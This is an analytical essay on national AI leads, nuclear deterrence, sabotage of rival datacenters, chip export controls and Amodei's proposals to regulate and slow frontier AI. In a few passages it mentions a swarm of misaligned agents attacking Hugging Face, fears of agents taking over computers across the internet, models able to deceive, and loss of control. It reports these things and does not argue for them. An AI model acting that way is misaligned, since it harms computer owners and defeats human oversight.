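Suppose one country is six months ahead, measured in months of progress at today's pace. Its better AI does more of the research, so each month of lead adds an extra 0.8 months of progress a year. The follower closes half the gap each year by learning from what the leader has done. After a year, the lead has gained 4.8 months and lost 3, so it has grown to 7.8 months. If each month of lead added only 0.3 months of progress, the lead would gain 1.8 months, lose 3 and shrink to 4.8.

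| Extra progress a year from each month of lead | Lead at the start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 months | 6 months | 7.8 | 10.1 | 13.2 |
| 0.5 months | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.3 months | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |

In general, the lead changes each year by a factor of 1 + a − c, where a is the extra progress from each month of lead and c is the share of the gap that the follower closes. Nobody knows the real values of a and c. Cunningham and colleagues' rough finding that self-improvement can't yet sustain acceleration suggests that a is modest for now, but they also thought the self-improvement loop was getting stronger.

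A lead can also become more dangerous without getting longer, because faster progress widens the gap in capability. Suppose the follower always reaches the leader's level six months late. If progress becomes four times as fast for both, the leader will be ahead by as much progress as would take two years at today's pace.

### Why followers stay close

So far, leads in AI have been short. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot make some of the leading open models, so these figures are also a rough guide to how far behind China is.

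Followers can learn from the leader by reading its published research, hiring people who have worked for it, and training their own models on its outputs, a method called distillation. Just knowing that something is possible also saves them from spending money on approaches that don't work.

Stealing the weights would be faster still. If the stolen model could do AI research, the thief would also gain the AI researchers that were supposed to keep the leader ahead. The ability to automate AI research, which makes a runaway lead possible, would also make theft more rewarding, so the leader would need extremely good security.

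Comparing released models can make the follower look closer than it is. Companies may use their best models internally for months before releasing them, if they release them at all. OpenAI's October mathematics results, for example, came from an unreleased model. The comparison also covers only how capable one copy is and leaves out how many copies each side can run.

The number of copies a country can run depends on how many chips it has, and Amodei believes China is several years behind the US in its ability to make advanced chips in quantity. If both countries had the same model but one had ten times as many chips, it could run ten million copies while the other ran one million. If research speed grew with the square root of the number of researchers, as in the earlier illustration, the country with more copies would do research about three times as fast. It would also have more chips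 left for experiments. A country that stole the model's weights would still be at this disadvantage if it had fewer chips.

A shortage of chips could then widen the gap between models. One reader of Amodei's essay cited Epoch AI's estimates that companies increase the computing power they use for training four- to fivefold a year, and that better methods have the same effect as a further threefold increase each year. The reader was calculating how a freeze on computing power would affect everyone, but the same calculation can be applied to a single country. A country that copied every new method but never got another chip would progress at about 40% of the leader's pace, so it would need roughly 12 years to match five years of the leader's progress. That is an extreme case, since China makes its own chips.

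A persistent lead is therefore more plausible than the gap between released models suggests, mainly because chips are harder to copy than ideas. But a country with fewer AI geniuses than the leader might be able to defend itself. Amodei doubts this, even for computer security, where defenders might otherwise keep up with attackers. His strongest opponents on this point think some of the best defences need very little AI.

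### What nuclear weapons would still prevent

In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that AI probably wouldn't end nuclear deterrence. They explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation.

Deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate devastatingly after a nuclear attack. Attacking a country that has this is suicidal, however rich or advanced the attacker is. Winter-Levy says contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", or which side cares more and will take greater risks. The US economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the US has limited influence over Russia on matters Russia considers vital. Together,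 the US and South Korea have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they can't compel it to do much either.

Amodei isn't sure nuclear deterrence would hold against a country of geniuses. He suggests that powerful AI might find and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. It might also take over a country through surveillance and propaganda alone, leaving no clear moment for a nuclear response. Even if the weapons still worked, an attacker could send a swarm of drones and bet that the defender wouldn't start a nuclear war over them. He accepts that all this may prove impossible but thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

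His reply is a good reason for nuclear states to check their defences, but a much weaker reason to expect an AI leader to disarm one of them, because he names the methods without explaining how they would work.

### Destroying every weapon at once

80,000 Hours discussed with Lalwani and Winter-Levy three ways an attacker could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The attacker could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also cut off the rival's leaders from their forces, or build missile defences good enough to stop any weapons that survived.

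Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but the oceans are noisy and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, from detectors that measure a steel hull's effect on the Earth's magnetic field, and from satellites that scan the surface for a wake. An attacker would still need huge numbers of sensors, some in waters its enemy controls. The enemy could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater speakers. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing even one could be catastrophic.

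AI looks more promising for finding the missile launchers that Russia and China move around on trucks. Satellites already collect more images than analysts can study, and machine learning is well suited to picking out trucks. An attacker wouldn't need an exact location, because it could use nuclear weapons to destroy everything in a small enough area. But the defender can hide its launchers under netting, build decoys or drive the trucks faster. Many of these measures are cheap and need no advanced technology, which counts against Amodei's claim that only comparable AI could provide a defence.

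Missile defence has a similar problem. Interceptors have less than half an hour to stop long-range missiles, and a decoy costs much less than an interceptor. Winter-Levy said the US was considering a system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles, but would definitely not stop a Russian attack. A country that couldn't get its missiles through could still send a nuclear torpedo or smuggle in a bomb.

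He thinks hacking is the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and also the hardest to assess. It might delay an order to retaliate long enough to help with the rest of the attack. Yet some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister, which may tell their commanders to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also can't rehearse on the real network, because a test might look like the start of a war.

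These difficulties reinforce one another, since the attacker has to overcome nearly all of them at once, without a full trial. AI might greatly improve each part of the plan without making a president willing to try it. History is not entirely reassuring, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy at times tracked Soviet submarines quite well, partly because they had to pass through narrow stretches of sea and partly because they were noisy. The Soviet Union took time to adapt, although the US was never able to destroy its entire arsenal.

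Strategists also disagree about how complete the attack would have to be. Many academics think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate America. The US government has long thought it worthwhile to limit the damage, since losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could give its owner leverage well before it made possible a strike that destroyed every weapon.

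AI might even make weapons harder to find. According to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, the RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI could improve military deception more than detection, and calls it a potential "fog of war machine". In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Burdette (2026) advises the American military to use AI for deception, among other things. If Geist is right, a country of geniuses would spend some of its time distinguishing real weapons from decoys designed by another country's AI.

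### If military engineering became cheap

The best challenge to the specialists comes from Pimpale (2026). *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* accepts that a disarming strike has been practically impossible, but attributes this to the expense of the necessary equipment. By the mid-2030s, it argues, AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and build, so the leader could afford several enormous projects at once.

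The leader could build a large network of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes and mobile launchers. Other satellites would use laser pulses to detect submarines up to 200 metres down in clear weather, and underwater drones would then follow them. The leader could also put tens of thousands of interceptors into space to stop any missiles that survived its attack. More accurate missiles would let it use much smaller warheads, so an attack might kill tens of thousands of people rather than tens of millions. Pimpale fears that this would make political leaders more willing to order an attack.

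He illustrates the economics with a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. At those prices, the side building missiles can easily outspend the side trying to stop them. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the defender would have the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and he forecasts a tenfold one. A tenfold reduction would make an interceptor cost the same as a missile, and cheap decoys would still favour the attacker.

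Pimpale's evidence from industry also supports a smaller saving. At two American rocket companies, research and development account for 28 to 48% of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22%. Most of this pays for mental work. If AI did all of it for free, the companies would still have 31 to 51% of their costs, so their products would be only two to three times cheaper. Pimpale points out that suppliers' prices would fall too. A device that helps a satellite work out which way it is facing may sell for $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts, and testing and development make up much of the difference. Savings like that could bring the total reduction closer to tenfold, but the remaining costs include welding, assembly and materials, which mental work alone can't eliminate.

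Time is a bigger problem for Pimpale's scenario. A lead of several months would be much too short to design, build and launch tens of thousands of satellites and interceptors. The follower would have similar AI long before the leader finished, and could use it to lower the cost of its own weapons. His argument therefore depends on a lead of several years, which requires either a runaway advantage or a lasting shortage of chips for the follower.

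Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that deterrence depends on whether AI gives one side new military abilities faster than the other can adapt. Rivals would notice thousands of new satellites and have time to respond, but they might not notice if better software suddenly found their launchers in images the leader already had. That would be more dangerous, although the leader would still have to trust the software enough to risk a nuclear war. He and Lalwani both think a very fast takeoff, in which AI becomes superhuman within weeks or months, could change their conclusion. Winter-Levy expects armies and governments to adapt more slowly than the technology, which would limit what the leader could do and slow its rivals' response.

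### From superiority to obedience

Even a country that could defeat all its rivals might not be able to rule them. For several years after 1945, only America had nuclear weapons, but it didn't use them to disarm the Soviet Union. Winter-Levy says its leaders didn't want another war and didn't think the public would accept such an attack. America later lost wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its enemies. He thinks people who talk about decisive strategic advantage often conflate different things, such as having better technology, winning a war and getting others to do what you want.

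These examples are less reassuring about a dictator, who might not share the American government's scruples. They also involve human soldiers, whose deaths made the wars unpopular at home. A government with millions of drones could continue an occupation without losing any soldiers, and it might control the population largely through AI surveillance. But it would first have to set up that surveillance, and a nuclear state that saw an occupation coming could still threaten to retaliate.

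Amodei's remaining scenario is a takeover so gradual that nobody knows when to respond. Lalwani and Winter-Levy don't rule out new forms of power that bypass nuclear weapons. But Winter-Levy says governments have had very mixed results, at best, when using sanctions, cyberattacks or propaganda to coerce nuclear-armed opponents. Amodei's scenario would need AI to be far more persuasive than these tools have been.

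Amodei doesn't think the leader should try to rule everyone. He told Patel that "the other side is always catching up", and that there are extreme actions the leader wouldn't be willing to take. His aim is a stronger position in negotiations, which is easier to achieve because even a temporary and incomplete advantage would help. That aim also makes it harder to justify racing on the grounds that the winner will take everything.

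In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner of the race won't rule the world, and if AI destroys deterrence, everyone is in danger, including the winner. Someone who thinks a dictator is certain to keep racing could answer that it's still better to be the winner in a dangerous world. But winning would then only limit a disaster, which is much less attractive than Amodei's "eternal 1991".

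### Rivals who would not wait

Each of these arguments assumes that rivals won't stop the leader's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang predicted that if one state seemed about to gain complete dominance through AI, others would sabotage its project to protect themselves. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains that this could mean cyberattacks on datacenters, or even physical strikes on the computers and power supplies used for training.

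Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compare it to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Under MAIM, each state refrains from trying to dominate the others because it expects them to sabotage the attempt. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* presents this as the likely default once governments understand what is at stake.

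The prediction poses a difficulty for Amodei's entente strategy, which openly seeks military superiority. A rival government that believed his description of the country of geniuses would have a strong reason to attack the datacenters before the democracies succeeded.

But sabotage is a much less reliable threat than nuclear retaliation. Everyone can tell when a nuclear bomb has exploded, whereas nobody has defined how much AI progress would justify an attack. Progress would also be hard to judge from outside, since a datacenter looks the same whether it is training an ordinary product or a system that could threaten the balance of power. A mistaken attack could start the war that the threat was supposed to prevent, while a state that waited for certainty might act too late. Pimpale also thinks direct attacks on datacenters or researchers would probably start wars, and that sabotage would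 work only early on, because a leader that was far enough ahead would already have trained the AI. The leader could also keep copies of the weights elsewhere.

MAIM also depends on how well nuclear deterrence works. A country that trusts its nuclear weapons to protect it has little reason to risk a war by bombing its rival's computers. It will consider sabotage only if it believes AI might soon make those weapons useless, a belief that would be dangerous even if it were wrong.

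Experts worried about AI's effect on nuclear stability long before anyone spoke of countries of geniuses. At workshops held by RAND, specialists in AI and nuclear security warned that AI might make one country much better at targeting another's nuclear weapons, and that the threatened country might then build more weapons or even consider striking first (Government Executive, 2018). *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as progress itself, affect the risks countries will take with nuclear weapons.

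Some likely responses would protect a country's weapons but increase the risk of accidents. Winter-Levy mentions driving mobile launchers faster and giving junior commanders the authority to fire in case an enemy cuts them off from their leaders. A reader of Pimpale's article thought such changes were a more urgent danger than the projects Pimpale described, because governments could change their procedures years before anyone built the satellites.

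Several researchers have looked for alternatives to racing and sabotage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes that the rivals restrain themselves, reassure each other and become harder to harm. Pimpale considers a treaty possible but doubts that the leader would have a reason to sign it, since only the follower would gain. This objection is strongest when the leader is confident of winning. A leader that expected sabotage, or wasn't sure it could control its own AI, would gain something from a treaty too.

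*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the US should prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled military advances, whichever country achieves them first and however fast AI improves. This approach doesn't require predicting how long a lead will last. Preparation might not be enough against a rival with a runaway advantage, but such a rival would be hard to stop by any other method too.

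Lalwani thinks governments should also be careful about describing advanced AI as a wonder weapon that they must have first, because such statements could make nuclear competition more dangerous. Amodei's comparison of a future conflict to a war between humans and mice is an example. He meant it to persuade democracies to stay ahead, but leaders in Beijing could also conclude from it that losing the race would leave them defenceless.

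## What governments have been asked to do

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic officially responded to a request from the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy for advice on a national plan for AI. It wrote that powerful AI could arrive in late 2026 or 2027, while President Trump was still in office, and suggested that officials picture it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" (Anthropic, 2025).

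The submission's definition was shorter than Amodei's. It listed expert ability, a remote worker's tools, long unsupervised tasks and control of physical equipment, but left out the millions of copies and their speed. Officials who hadn't read the original essay could infer the number of geniuses only from the word "country".

Most of the requests followed from treating such a system as a national asset. Thieves would want it, so Anthropic asked for better security standards and for intelligence agencies to share warnings with AI companies. It might help people make weapons, so Anthropic wanted the government to be able to test any model, foreign or domestic. The company reported that DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about biological weapons, even when the questions made a malicious purpose clear. Anthropic also expected that training one leading model would take about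 five gigawatts of electricity by 2027, and asked for 50 more gigawatts for the industry by then. It repeated the phrase when it asked for official surveys to track the effects of AI on work.

Anthropic wrote a good deal about keeping America dominant and very little about loss of control. The closest it came to addressing loss of control was asking for a study of how to secure and control highly independent models. Ten months later, Amodei used the same image of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to describe a possible hostile power.

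The administration published its AI Action Plan that July. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed what the plan said about power supply, government use of AI, testing and security, much of which matched the company's own requests. It still called for strict export controls and a standard for openness about how companies develop AI.

### Chips for China

Anthropic's submission asked the government to stop sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for China. The H20 is worse than Nvidia's H100 for the first stage of training but very good at generating text. Anthropic pointed out that reinforcement learning involves generating a lot of text. Running copies of a finished model does too, so a country with a good model would need this kind of chip to run a large population of copies.

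Anthropic also wanted more money for enforcement, and it wanted to require agreements with countries at high risk of smuggling before they could host more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a licence, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit.

In January 2026, Amodei also argued that the critical period for building the country of geniuses would very probably come before China could make enough advanced chips of its own. He compared selling China these chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that an American company had made the missile casings.

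By June, Amodei had raised the population of his imaginary country from 50 million to 100 million. He assigned ten million geniuses each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He wrote that a nation three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The actual gap is much smaller. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that in November he put America's lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His comparison therefore describes a lead that export controls might create.

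The case for selling chips to China is based on trade. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued in 2025 that Chinese developers who used American chips would come to depend on them. Hindustan Times' *US lawmakers push tougher AI chip export curbs on China* reports that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, pushed for easier rules so that the company could sell more advanced chips abroad. On this view, a ban gives up income, leaves the market to the Chinese chipmaker Huawei and gives Beijing more reason to become self-sufficient. Amodei objects that people are applying ideas from the internet and telecommunications to AI, which he says is more like nuclear weapons.

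The point about Huawei is weak for now. Business Today's *US wants tighter restrictions on AI chip sales to China* reports that Huawei admits it can't meet demand at home, and that China still depends on Nvidia's processors for its most advanced models. Extra Nvidia chips would therefore mostly add to China's supply instead of replacing Huawei's. China's dependence gives Washington leverage only over future deliveries, since it can't take back chips already sold. But Amodei's case for the controls depends heavily on his timetable. If powerful AI takes ten years to arrive instead of two, China may have good chips of its own by then, and the controls will have cost American companies sales and helped a competitor to grow.

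At first, government policy moved away from what he had asked for. The government let Nvidia sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, on a case-by-case basis. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia led the lobbying in 2025, with White House backing, that removed the Gain AI Act from the annual defence bill. The act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips.

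Three stricter measures entered the Senate's defence bill in 2026, and China objected, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Much of their momentum came from news reports in November saying that US intelligence suspected a woman who had had an affair with Huang of spying for China. She was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American authorities were already investigating on suspicion of smuggling Nvidia chips. China's foreign ministry called the espionage allegations unfounded, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had commented on the measures and added provisions to one, but had not endorsed them.

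On 3 December, the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed agreed to include all three measures in the final bill. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes these measures and a fourth, and Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) gives the length of the proposed ban.

| Measure | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
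|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales to China of chips in the class of Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and give Congress more say over export rules | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track where advanced chips are and report suspected smuggling | Cleared for the defence bill |
| Match Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing chipmaking equipment for China | Cleared for the defence bill |
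| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign datacenters | A separate proposal |

Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, although it has passed one every year for more than half a century. The H200 was still legal to sell with a licence, but Nvidia said it had stopped selling the chip to China and had begun to signal that it might support some limits. On 17 November, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments to Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power.

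Amodei had called for the Match and Overwatch acts in June, so he may soon get much of what he wanted. An 18-month ban would roughly cover the "year or two" in which he expects powerful AI. But the scandal played a role, so it is hard to tell how much his argument persuaded anyone in Congress.

### Disclosure before tests

Amodei was slower to ask for firm limits on AI companies. In 2023 and 2024, he expected AI to become dangerous but didn't know exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might have forced companies to do a lot of useless work while missing the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary rules. When the company fixed safety requirements in advance, the ones that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the effort. Such mistakes are harder to correct in a law than in a company's own rules.

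Amodei wanted governments to start by requiring AI developers to publish their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. Lawmakers could then use that evidence to write more precise rules. Anthropic supported such laws in California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027) and Illinois (SB 315). Lawfare argued that legislators should share Amodei's humility, because the definitions of AI in many bills may not fit future models. It also noted that he wanted new rules to spare small companies not working on the most advanced AI.

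Amodei wants governments to restrict chips on the basis of a forecast, but on regulation he was willing to wait for evidence. The difference is partly reasonable, because a government can restrict chips without knowing how AI will go wrong, and can relax the restrictions later. People designing a test for dangerous behaviour, however, have to specify which behaviour to look for. But critics can point out that chip controls mainly cost other companies money, and that disclosure costs Anthropic little.

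Disclosure alone doesn't stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, and the company may write its disclosures just to satisfy the regulator. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept another for its own use. If even a company that supported the law treats it partly as paperwork, reluctant companies probably will too.

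By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. Claude Mythos Preview had shown that AI could seriously threaten computer security, and he expected biological risks to follow. He compared AI to aeroplanes, which need approval before they can carry passengers. He proposed that independent testers assess the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model's release, but only because of those dangers. He added that the most powerful AI might one day be more like nuclear material than an aeroplane and need much tougher rules.

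### Arming democracies, within limits

Amodei wants democracies to use AI in their armed forces because, if a country of geniuses would decide wars, a democracy without one would be defenceless. In June he proposed that a coalition share AI-powered drones, cyberdefences and intelligence. Anthropic's 2025 submission had already urged the Defense Department to use all its existing powers to buy AI faster.

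In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government then labeled the company a "supply chain risk," a designation meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage American systems. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

Amodei thinks the law has fallen behind, so "any lawful purpose" restricts less than it appears to. Government agencies can buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk, and AI would make that data far more revealing. In his June essay, he asked legislators to close this loophole and to ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States. He wanted courts and senior officers to oversee such weapons abroad, perhaps through a legal panel that could switch them off. He also thought anyone facing government action,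 such as a prosecution, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's.

The dispute raises the question of whether a private supplier should decide how an elected government defends the country. Amodei's image strengthens the objection that it should not, because no government would let a contractor keep a veto over an army, and he says AI will matter more than any army. He answers that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks on its power. That is a good argument for his proposed laws, which elected representatives would have to approve, but a weaker defence of contract terms that one company sets, especially since the military can turn to a less demanding supplier.

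### From "untenable" to a speed limit

In January, Amodei thought that slowing AI substantially was untenable. By September he had changed his mind, for two reasons. AI was helping to build its successors, which he saw as the main cause of the recent acceleration, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

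He also thought extra time had become more useful. When campaigners called for a pause in 2023, AI models couldn't yet act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models have the relevant faults, so researchers can learn from them. He believed one or two more years before AI reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

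According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all expressed support. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access, as Anthropic had. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, and that companies might instead keep new abilities from the public. Holding back releases wouldn't deal with Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

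Trump and the Chinese government both rejected the proposal. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls and do more to stop competitors from stealing American models or training on their outputs without permission.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was making AI more dangerous but asked why the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. A slowdown that froze the companies' positions would benefit the leader. Amodei has since written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

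### What has followed

Six METR researchers have been working inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The White House encouraged similar steps in a voluntary accord with AI companies, and it agreed with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. But thezvi doubts that the evaluators have as much access as employees do, because the companies also want to protect their trade secrets. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic and OpenAI continued to release frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it began selling shares to the public.

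On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
2. Independent testers would examine the models and audit the companies.
3. Evaluators would work inside each company.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without people.
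5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a new model can help develop future ones. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on any new model that advances the frontier, with an exception for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. If each model had to wait that long before working on the next, there could be at most four to six generations a year, compared with 26 under the 14-day rule. The wait would give people time to study each model, but it wouldn't limit how much better the next one could be. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI similarly objected that nothing in the plan would stop progress from becoming dramatically faster than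 it is today.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and stopped general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that Anthropic had moved staff to alignment and security and planned to move another 100.

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. If every American developer waited six weeks and Chinese developers didn't, the delay would use up about 12 to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. The additional year or two he hoped for in September would use up all of it, unless chip controls also slowed China or Beijing agreed to slow down.

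Critics objected to the plan for different reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, said Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without addressing how to align the officials who would control it. He thought rules aimed only at rich companies would let those companies write them and shut out newcomers. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project feared that regulators would approve dangerous models because nobody knows how to measure a model's future risks. A regulator captured by the companies could both shut out newcomers and approve dangerous models.

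Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would fight for them. He said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it threatened imminent catastrophe. In the November essay, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed, and wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. He promised to make legislation one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested testing this by writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, which may improve the chances of such a bill, but Trump could veto it.

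### One image, opposite policies

The politicians who want the strictest limits on AI start from much the same prediction as Amodei. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. The ban would presumably apply to the AI Amodei describes, and so rule out the cures he hopes it will find.

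Anthropic used the country of geniuses in 2025 as a reason to build power stations quickly, and Amodei now supports limits on how fast AI can build more AI. The image isn't enough to choose between these policies, because it describes only how capable the AI would be. The choice also depends on whether its builders will be able to control it by the time they have built it. If they can, the country is a national asset, and a government that expects a rival to build one has good reason to build its own first. Otherwise, finishing first only brings the danger sooner. Between January and September, Amodei became less confident that safety work would keep up, and he moved towards restraint without changing his view of what the geniuses could do.

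A second premise, about what China would do, affects how much restraint Amodei can accept. He still considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also opposes a pause because of AI's benefits and because he believes AI can be built safely. thezvi asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. If he would, China is the main obstacle, and diplomacy matters more than anything Anthropic does alone. If he wouldn't, his position depends on his belief that companies can build powerful AI safely. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would recognise its mistake.
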